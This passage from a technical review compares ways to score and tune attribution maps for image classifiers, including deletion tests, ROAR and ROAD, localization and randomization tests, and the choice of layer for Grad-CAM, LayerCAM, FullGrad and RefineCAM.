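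However, a setting can make a map both more stable and more faithful. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts when the image is altered and the change that occurs. On MNIST digits, applying SmoothGrad to the plain gradient cut its sensitivity to image changes from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet, the map with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, was also the most sensitive in the comparison, at 1.33 against 1.16 for the plain gradient. They had designed that map to predict the effect of removing square patches.

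## Judging which setting gives the better explanation

Choosing between two settings requires a way to score the quality of their maps. Nobody knows the true explanation for a real photograph, because it depends on what the network learned, so the maps can't be scored by comparing them with it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tumour classifier trained on X-rays where every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to detect the cross, so the faithful map highlights the cross, and a user who expects to see the tumour will call that map bad.

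Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by altering the image, the network or the training data and checking whether the map is consistent with the result. Each test also has its own settings.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion, also called pixel flipping, tests whether the highest-scoring pixels matter to the network:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fill value such as black, a few at a time.
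3. Record the network's output for the class after each step.
4. Average the recorded outputs.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write this as

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} S_c(x_{k}),$$

where $x_k$ is the image without its top k pixels and L is the largest number of pixels removed. A low value is good. Suppose the class probability falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three steps when the map comes from one noise level, and to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 when it comes from another. The averages are 0.27 and 0.57, so the first noise level wins.

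Insertion starts from an image containing only the fill value and restores the pixels, highest-scoring first. Here a high average is good. Both tests can also start with the least relevant pixels, which tests the bottom of the ranking instead of the top. Deletion should then leave the output high for as long as possible.

The result depends on how many pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15%, because the more pixels an image loses, the less it looks like the training data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, compared IG with LRP and with occlusion (covering parts of the image). IG's curve fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off, so an early cut-off would favour IG more than a late one.

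The choice between logits and probabilities matters here too. Domeniconi and colleagues track probabilities, while Gevaert and colleagues track logits. Because a class's logit doesn't show whether another class now scores higher, Gevaert and colleagues also measure the smallest number of pixels whose removal changes the predicted class.

Deletion uses only the ranking of the pixels, whereas Sensitivity-n, a test by Ancona and colleagues, also uses their attribution scores. It removes many random sets of n pixels and correlates each set's total score with the resulting drop in output. A hundred random sets give little information about an image with 50,000 pixels, so Gevaert and colleagues remove random segments instead, which gave a much clearer signal on large images.

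### Fill value, patch size and removal order

No pixel value represents missing content. Gevaert and colleagues compare three common ways to fill in removed pixels. Using the dataset's average colour leaves pixels that already had that colour unchanged. Random values destroy the content but add sharp artificial noise. Blurring adds less noise but leaves some of the content intact.

The output can therefore drop because evidence was lost or because the damaged image is unusual. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included randomly chosen pixels in a deletion test to separate the two causes, and concluded that both contribute.

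In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues at UCLouvain and other Belgian institutions measured how much the fill value affects the ranking of attribution methods. They scored nine methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, along with three dummy maps that explain nothing: random noise, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the centre. They repeated six faithfulness scores with black, white and two kinds of random fill, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

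For five of the six scores, every correlation between fills was below 0.9. For pixel flipping, some were below 0.2, which means that changing the fill reversed the order of about 40% of the pairs. The exception was Selectivity, whose correlations stayed above 0.85. It removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels instead of single pixels.

Another weakness is that none of the six scores reliably ranked all three dummy maps at the bottom across the networks and datasets. On ResNet-50, for example, Pixel flipping and Selectivity both gave the random map a good rank.

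Gevaert and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that constant, blurred and random fills gave largely redundant results on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion. But they describe correlating the scores within each method and then averaging over methods, so the figures measure whether the same *images* score high under both fills. For some images, the network's prediction changes easily whichever map guides the removal, which would produce such a correlation even if the ranking of the methods changed between fills. Comparing settings requires the ranking, so the result of Stassin and colleagues, who advise using several fills, is more relevant.

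Patch size and fill value also interact. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered growing numbers of superpixels with different colours. Any single colour, whether black, white or pink, hid the content well. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less, and hid even less as the superpixels got smaller, because small superpixels are already nearly uniform in colour.

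The order of removal, most relevant or least relevant pixels first, can also reverse a ranking. Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, address both problems by combining the two orders into one measure, and report consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling in pixels. To see how combining the orders can help, suppose that removing 20% of the pixels with a harsh fill leaves a class probability of 0.2 when the most relevant go first and 0.5 when the least relevant go first, while a gentle fill leaves 0.5 and 0.8. Each probability depends heavily on the fill, but the difference between the two orders is 0.3 with either fill.

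### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a different remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The user removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels missing, a loss of accuracy should mean a loss of information. The method was tested on artificial data with a ranking that put the known informative inputs last. Accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the removal reached the informative ones.

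ROAR takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Tuning a setting with ROAR would require a similar series of runs for every candidate value.

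ROAR also tests a newly trained network, which can rely on different features from the original. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their ears and the map correctly highlights the ears. Once the ears are removed, the new network can learn to use the tails, and its accuracy stays high. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that it measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which pixels the original network used.

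The holes can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important removes the object, but the new network then uses the position of the hole to get the answer. The accuracy doesn't drop, so the good map gets a bad score.

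They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels were removed, and x′ the filled-in image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. Only the first term on the right concerns the surviving pixel values, which the test is meant to assess. If the fill makes the holes easy to spot, x′ determines M, so the last term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class affects the result.

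The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from IG combined with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

### ROAD

To make the holes harder to spot, Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

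If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so a solver handles them together. A little random noise (σ = 0.1) then hides the regularity of the filled-in values. Rong and colleagues call the procedure ROAD (RemOve And Debias), and it needs no retraining.

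They tested it on CIFAR-10 with eight methods: IG, guided backpropagation and three noise-averaged variants of each. The table gives the rank correlation between the method rankings produced by different versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs. least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs. least relevant first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
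| Retraining vs. none, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs. none, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill, the two removal orders gave unrelated results. With the neighbour fill, their results mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's finished maps made its ROAR result as good as Grad-CAM's. Smoothing a finished map uses no further information from the network, so the gain probably doesn't reflect a better explanation of the network's reasoning. This bias matters for tuning because many attribution settings change how smooth a map is, such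 as the layer in Grad-CAM and the number of samples in SmoothGrad. If one setting gets a higher ROAD score, a user can blur the maps from the other settings to a similar smoothness and score them again to check whether smoothness explains the difference.

### Comparing maps with object masks

Localization scores need no fill value because they compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. A common version takes as many top-scoring pixels as the outline contains and computes the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If the object covers 100 pixels and 60 of the top 100 fall inside it, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

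Such a score measures how closely a map matches the outline a person drew. In the X-ray example, the map of the tumour would score higher than the map of the cross. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that some bird species in ImageNet appear only against particular backgrounds, such as trees, so a network may well use the branches. A map that shows this scores lower. The fixed central blob that Stassin and colleagues used as a dummy would score well on images with centred subjects.

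Localization is more informative when the user knows what caused the prediction, as with the planted patterns of Yang and colleagues. Impact Coverage, one of the scores that Gevaert and colleagues tested, measures the overlap between the top-scoring pixels and a patch pasted into the image to change the network's prediction. The patch caused the change, though perhaps only part of it was needed. These patches also tend to have strong contrasts, so a map that merely highlights busy texture can score well.

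### Randomising the network

The parameter-randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map for the same image after each layer. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

In an early workshop version of that work, IG appeared to fail on MNIST because the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network stayed close to 1. In their reply, *A Note About*, IG co-inventors Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this to two choices in the analysis.

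One was the treatment of pixels with a score of zero. With a black baseline, IG gives zero to every black pixel, which means nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, whatever the network. Taking absolute values puts all these zeros in a tie at the bottom of both rankings. If a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image works out as

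$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 for q = 0.5 and 0.98 for q = 0.8, although the two maps share only the zeros. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. IG multiplies by the pixel values, and multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers is enough to give a correlation of 0.42.

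The other choice was to ignore the signs of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that the result depended on how the test was run, but it covers only IG and 50 MNIST images, and they say they haven't shown the method to be trustworthy.

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the test on eight datasets, randomizing every layer. The plain gradient, gradient times input and IG passed on all of them, and guided backpropagation failed. XRAI, which sums IG scores over image regions, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets. Gevaert and colleagues counted a correlation above 0.2 as a failure in the main study and above 0.05 in a worked example, so the threshold is another setting to choose.

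The test can rule out a setting but can't rank the settings that pass, because a noisy map has a low correlation with almost anything. In Stassin and colleagues' experiments, the random dummy did well on this test because it changed every time. Similarly, SmoothGrad with 5 samples could get a lower correlation than SmoothGrad with 200 without giving a better explanation.

### Synthetic images with known answers

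Researchers who build the images themselves can control which pixels are informative. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background can't help the network, and any score given to background pixels is an error. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All four networks tested reached about 99% accuracy.

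To find out which quality scores can be trusted, Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods, measured each map's cosine similarity to the true shape, and checked which scores tracked that similarity. They repeated the comparison on *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a dataset of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts can be removed one at a time.

One of the scores under test was Average Drop, a popular measure for CAM methods that dates from the Grad-CAM++ paper. It multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted regions stay visible, and measures the relative loss in class probability:

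$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p_c(x) - p_c(x \odot M)\big)}{p_c(x)}$$

M is the map scaled from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Lower values are better. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with $p_c(x \odot M)$ in the denominator, probably by mistake. With that denominator, a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would give a drop of 8 instead of 0.89, but the composite score below uses 1 − AD, which only makes sense if AD stays between 0 and 1.

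A map of all ones leaves the image untouched and gets a perfect Average Drop. ADCC tries to prevent this by taking the harmonic mean of three quantities, which is low whenever one of them is low:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the average value of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image.

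Domeniconi and colleagues found that a trivial map, HalfCAM, can score well despite this defence. It gives every pixel 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by this map only dims it, and a network can often still recognise it. If the probability doesn't drop, the terms are 1, 0.5 and 1, so ADCC is 0.75 even though the map contains no information. On 1,000 ImageNet images, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods, but its ROAD score was low.

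Their own composite, ARCC, therefore replaces 1 − AD with ROAD:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

ROAD here is the class probability after removing the least relevant pixels minus the probability after removing the most relevant ones, averaged over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels. On the shapes, ARCC tracked the true answer better than any other score. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average Drop came last on both.

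The result on the shapes may make ARCC look slightly better than it is. Compact maps have high cosine similarity with a small shape, and the complexity term in ARCC also favours compact maps. The outline of a shape is also an imperfect ground truth, since a network might recognise a square by one corner.

### Rescaling a map without changing its order

Domeniconi and colleagues also show that changing the values in a map can change its ARCC score without changing its ROAD score. They raised every value in one Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8. This keeps the order of the pixels but brightens the weak ones, so that 0.1 becomes 0.75 and 0.01 becomes 0.56. ROAD stayed at 0.71 because it uses only the order, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

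They count this as an advantage of ARCC, which can distinguish a focused map from one that lights up the whole image. But someone who started from the brightened map could raise ARCC from 0.63 to 0.83 by increasing the contrast, without learning anything new about the network. If coherency stayed near 1, the figures imply that brightening raised the average value of the map from about 0.17 to 0.57, which would account for the whole fall in ARCC.

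A user who tunes with ARCC should therefore fix the scaling of the maps first and report ROAD alongside ARCC. If ARCC improves and ROAD doesn't, the new setting may only have made the map sparser. These precautions apply especially to comparisons between methods, as when Domeniconi and colleagues use ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, their technique for combining maps from several layers.

### Whether results carry over to other data

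Published comparisons mostly use a few standard datasets, and their results may not hold for other datasets. Gevaert and colleagues applied a broad set of methods and scores to eight datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified images from each. The results varied strongly between datasets.

Their comparison of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP is close to a test of one setting, the number of baselines. DeepLIFT explains an output by its difference from the output at a baseline input. DeepSHAP averages such explanations over many baselines, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80% of the images by most scores. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of the images by almost every score. A user who chose between the two methods by testing them on MNIST would therefore have picked the worse one for ImageNet.

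The scores also disagreed with one another on the same data. On the larger images, coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's did best on some scores, and fine-grained maps such as DeepSHAP's did best on others. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) raise the related concern that most scores were developed for ordinary photographs and may not suit other kinds of image, such as aerial and satellite images.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a separate benchmark for each application. Their procedure is meant for choosing a method, but it works equally well with settings in place of methods:

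1. Run many scores and fills on a small pilot sample (they used 64 images).
2. Drop the scores that rank the candidates differently from image to image. They measure this consistency with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance, and dropped scores below 0.3.
3. Among scores that are highly correlated, keep one.
4. Discard any candidate that fails the randomization test.
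5. Score the rest on a larger sample (they used 256 images), together with a random map, and discard those that don't clearly beat it.
6. Compare the best candidates in pairs, and report the share of images on which each one wins.

The last step helps show whether extra computation is worthwhile. If 500 noisy copies beat 50 on only 53% of the images, it may not be. A tuned setting also needs a final check on images not used for tuning, because tuning can overfit to the score being optimised.

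### Which score suits which purpose

The right score depends on how the reader will use the attribution map. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant, who will act on the listed factors and needs every one to be real, with a scientist looking for leads, who can weed out false ones but doesn't want to miss a true one. For the applicant, the score should test the top of the ranking. For the scientist, it should test the bottom, where a missed factor would be.

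| Purpose | Suitable score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pixels that drive one prediction | Deletion, most relevant first | Repeat with several fills |
| Make sure nothing important is left out | Deletion, least relevant first | Repeat with several fills |
| Use the size of the scores, not just their order | Sensitivity-n or infidelity | Remove segments if the images are large |
| Choose a default for a whole dataset | ROAD, both orders combined | Compare maps of similar smoothness |
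| Keep maps focused for human readers | ARCC together with ROAD | Fix the scaling beforehand |
| Learn which pixels are informative in the data | ROAR | Don't read it as a test of the original network |
| Check whether the network looks at the object | Localization | Establish the map's faithfulness by another test first |
| Rule out maps that ignore the network | Parameter randomization | Keep the signs and leave out pixels that are zero by construction |
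| Check a quality score before relying on it | Synthetic images and dummy maps | Confirm the result on the real data |

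## Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM and the other CAM methods add up the activation maps of one layer, which the user has to pick. The choice sets the resolution of the attribution map. It also changes what the map explains, because the map traces the class score back to that layer's activations but doesn't show how earlier layers produced them.

### Resolution and class evidence

Convolutional networks shrink their activation maps in stages. The table shows this for ResNet-18, a common network with four stages, with a 224 × 224 pixel image. A cell is the square of the image that corresponds to one position in the activation map. The receptive field is the larger square of pixels that can influence that position. The network's filter sizes and strides determine the size of the receptive field.

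| After stage | Map size | Number of cells | Cell width | Receptive field width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 4 pixels | 43 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 pixels | 99 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 pixels | 211 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 pixels | 435 pixels |

After the last stage, the map has only 49 scores for the whole image. Interpolation turns them into smooth blobs but adds no information, so the map can't locate the edge of an object much more precisely than 32 pixels. After the first stage, the cells are only 4 pixels wide, but the filters there respond to edges and textures, which occur in images of every class. Domeniconi and colleagues describe attribution maps from such layers as noisy and poor at distinguishing classes.

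How much the coarseness matters depends on the task. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist checking whether a mole's border is irregular, for whom a blob over the mole is useless. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network to outline objects. The network missed some bicycles, possibly because a 14 × 14 map can't capture such thin shapes.

Dubost, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks*, faced the same problem with tiny brain lesions in 2,202 scans. Grad-CAM maps from the first layers highlighted large brain structures and didn't help to find the lesions. They instead changed the network to a U-Net, which shrinks its activation maps and then enlarges them again, so that the last ones were as large as the scan. Maps from this network gave the fewest false detections in all four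 brain regions they tested. This approach is only possible when the architecture can still be chosen.

A bright cell in a deep layer is also a less precise guide to position than it appears. The activations at that position raised the score, but they can depend on pixels anywhere in their receptive field, which in the last stage of ResNet-18 is larger than the image. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence, but the map doesn't show how much.

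### How the last convolutional layer became the default

The default is older than Grad-CAM. The original CAM method worked only for networks whose last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which averages each activation map to a single number, and then into one linear layer. In such a network the logit is, apart from a constant,

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

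where $w_k^c$ is the weight from filter k to class c. The bracket on the right is the exact contribution of position (i, j) to the logit, and these contributions form the CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM gives the same map up to scale, because the derivative of the logit is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position and averaging it over positions loses nothing.

At earlier layers the derivative varies with position, so averaging it loses information. Suppose a filter responds to stripes with an activation of 1 on both a cat and a fence, and the derivative of the cat score is +3 at the cat and −1 at the fence. The average is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the cat and the fence the same score. If the derivatives were +1 and −1, the average would be 0 and the filter would contribute nothing to the map. Shallow layers suit Grad-CAM less well because their filters are less specific to a class and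 a single weight per filter can't correct for that.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers by eye, using maps for the class "tiger cat" at different convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. They found that localization got steadily worse towards the shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but changed a lot wherever the network reduced its resolution. Only the maps from the last group of layers covered the right animal. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly.

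The same appendix reports the localization error for five variants of Grad-CAM, such as leaving out the final ReLU, but none changes the layer. The default was therefore based at first on a plausible argument and a few pictures, and convention then helped to spread it. Dubost and colleagues remark that being able to use any layer makes the choice "less obvious and objective", and they used the last one to make Grad-CAM more comparable with the other methods they tested.

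### Comparing methods at the same layer

Users normally apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and IG at the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that Grad-CAM then has a much easier task, since it explains only the last part of the network. To compare methods fairly, they split the network into two functions,

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big),$$

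and treat the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as if it were the input. Any attribution method can then run at any layer. IG at the last layer, for example, follows a path between two sets of activations instead of two images.

They scored the methods with a grid test:

1. Select images that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
2. Arrange four of them, all from different classes, in a 2 × 2 grid.
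3. Compute the attribution map of the whole grid for one of the four classes.
4. Divide the positive scores inside that class's image by all the positive scores in the grid.

If the positive scores add up to 10 and those in the correct image add up to 6, the result is 0.6. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform map gets 0.25.

The test can penalize a faithful map when two images look alike. In a grid with two breeds of dog, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other, and a map that shows this would lose points. Rao and colleagues built a stricter version in which each image passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The other three images can't affect the class score, so any attribution to them is an error. They also placed the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class.

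In the first grid test, on VGG11 and ResNet18, the gradient methods' positive scores at the pixels fell outside the correct image almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, IG and gradient times input localized about as well as Grad-CAM. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the pixels, its median localization score on VGG11 fell below that of a uniform map.

For ResNet18, part of this agreement follows from algebra. As Rao and colleagues note, the network's last layer feeds directly into global average pooling, so all positions get the same gradient. Gradient times input, summed over the filters, then equals the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU, and so does IG with a baseline of zero activations, up to a constant factor. Both methods must therefore score the same as Grad-CAM in a test that counts only positive values. VGG11 has several nonlinear layers after its last convolution,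 so the agreement there is more informative.

The methods differed again on the stricter test. IG and gradient times input were close to perfect at every layer, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected image is zero. Grad-CAM at the last layer marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one could influence the score. As in the cat and fence example, Grad-CAM gives each filter one weight for the whole grid, so the filter contributes to the map wherever it is active.

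*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the work to seven convolutional networks and to every depth. The localization of IG and gradient times input improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which weights each filter by how much the score drops without it, localized poorly except near the last layer. Moving Grad-CAM back a stage to get a finer map is therefore likely to lose much of its localization. LRP scored highly at all depths, but the result depends on its propagation rules. Rao and colleagues suspect that the main rule they used benefits from favouring positive contributions, since the test counts only those.

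### Consequences for published comparisons

Benchmarks that rank Grad-CAM above IG usually apply the two methods at different layers, so the ranking is weak evidence that Grad-CAM's way of weighting gradients is better than IG's. The ranking is still useful to someone who only wants to know where the object is, because that person would use a last-layer Grad-CAM map.

Much of the gap may come from noise that a blur can remove. Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level IG maps and measured how closely their per-image localization scores correlated with those of last-layer Grad-CAM. A blur with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels raised the rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet18. A last-layer cell of ResNet18 is also 32 pixels wide, so the blur brought IG down to roughly Grad-CAM's resolution. With a blur twice as wide, IG localized better than Grad-CAM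 on VGG11, even though it explained the entire network.

Blurring did not help every method. For gradient times input on ResNet18, no blur width raised the correlation above 0.18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which recentres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added batch normalization layers to VGG11, blurring stopped helping there too.

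*Playing the network backward* (2026) examines resolution separately from the layer. It uses the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the object. When several pixels tie for the top score, a common software package counts a hit if any of them falls on the object. In a map made of superpixels, hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie, so such maps have many chances to score a hit. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, another method that hides superpixels. Averaging every map within the same 16 × 16-pixel squares then brought the leading methods closer together, but Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and one form of LRP still led on ResNet-50.

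Finished maps are easy to pool to a common grid, but pooling equalises only their resolution. A last-layer map still leaves out most of the network. Readers of a published comparison need to check each method's layer and resolution before drawing conclusions about the method itself.

### LayerCAM

LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to make shallower layers usable. It gives each position its own weight instead of one weight per filter:

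$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example with the stripes, the cat now scores 3 and the fence 0. HiResCAM similarly multiplies each activation map by its gradients position by position (Omae and Takahashi, 2025, *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*), but it keeps the counter-evidence that LayerCAM removes by discarding negative derivatives before it adds up the filters. If one filter contributes +2 at a position and another −3, LayerCAM returns 2 there, while HiResCAM returns −1.

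The evidence for the position-wise weights is fairly good. In the stricter grid test, Rao and colleagues found that LayerCAM was the only CAM method that did not mark the second copy of the class. Domeniconi and colleagues applied LayerCAM to the shallowest stage of four networks and scored the maps with ARCC, their own composite quality score. LayerCAM beat Grad-CAM++ on all four, for example by 0.52 to 0.37 on ResNet18. But when Rao and colleagues applied LayerCAM at the input pixels, where it resembles gradient times input, its maps were weak and noisy. LayerCAM makes more layers usable, but the user still has to choose among them.

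### FullGrad

FullGrad, from 2019, avoids the choice by using every layer. It relies on an identity for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{l}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} b^{l}_{k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z^{l,k}_{ij}}$$

Here $b^l_k$ is the bias of filter k in layer l, and $z^{l,k}_{ij}$ is the filter's output at one position before the ReLU. The first term is gradient times input. Each bias in the second term produces a map with the resolution of its layer, and the two terms add up to the full score.

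For example, in the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the first section, at x = 0.5 the input contributes 0.5, the constant inside the ReLU contributes −1, and the constant outside it contributes +1. These contributions add up to the output, 0.5.

To make a picture, FullGrad takes the absolute value of each map, rescales it, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the results. This breaks the exact accounting (in the example, the absolute values add up to 2.5) and merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) left FullGrad out of a pointing-game comparison on the grounds that its maps hardly depend on the class. If that is right, FullGrad loses the dependence on class that made the last layer attractive. It is better suited to showing which parts of an image matter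 to the network in general than which parts matter for one class among several.

### RefineCAM

Domeniconi and colleagues propose to combine layers by multiplication. Their RefineCAM takes any CAM method, computes its map at a chosen layer l and at all deeper layers in a list $\mathcal{L}$, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{l,\text{Refine}} = \prod_{l' \in \mathcal{L},\; l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

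The method then rescales the product to run from 0 to 1. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. With four layers, a pixel on the object might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for a product of 0.58. An edge in the background might score 0.9 in the shallowest map but 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the deeper ones, for a product of 0.01. The shallow map supplies the detail, and the deep maps remove whatever doesn't belong to the class. The method can't restore a region that any one map misses.

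Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean ARCC of the map from the shallowest stage, then of the refined map. ScoreCAM weights each filter by the class score of the image masked with that filter's activation map. ShapleyCAM derives its weights from game theory, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
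|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

The score rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It fell for Guided Grad-CAM on every network, and for every method except ScoreCAM on Swin-Tiny, the only transformer. LayerCAM gained less than Grad-CAM++ on the three convolutional networks, perhaps because its position-wise weights had already removed some of the noise. The scores vary widely between images, with standard deviations of around 0.3, so a higher mean doesn't guarantee a better map for a given image.

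These results compare RefineCAM with maps from the shallowest stage, where CAM methods are known to be weak. The table contains no last-layer maps, so it doesn't show whether RefineCAM would improve on the usual practice of using last-layer Grad-CAM.

The choice of score raises another doubt, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 tends to lower a map's average value, which raises its ARCC. Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the N-th root of the product for N layers. Taking the root keeps the order of the pixels and therefore the ROAD score, apart from random noise in the test. Yet the product got a higher ARCC for four of the five methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. That advantage comes from contrast rather than a better choice of pixels. The gains over the shallow maps may also come partly from contrast, and ROAD scores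 for the main table would show how much.

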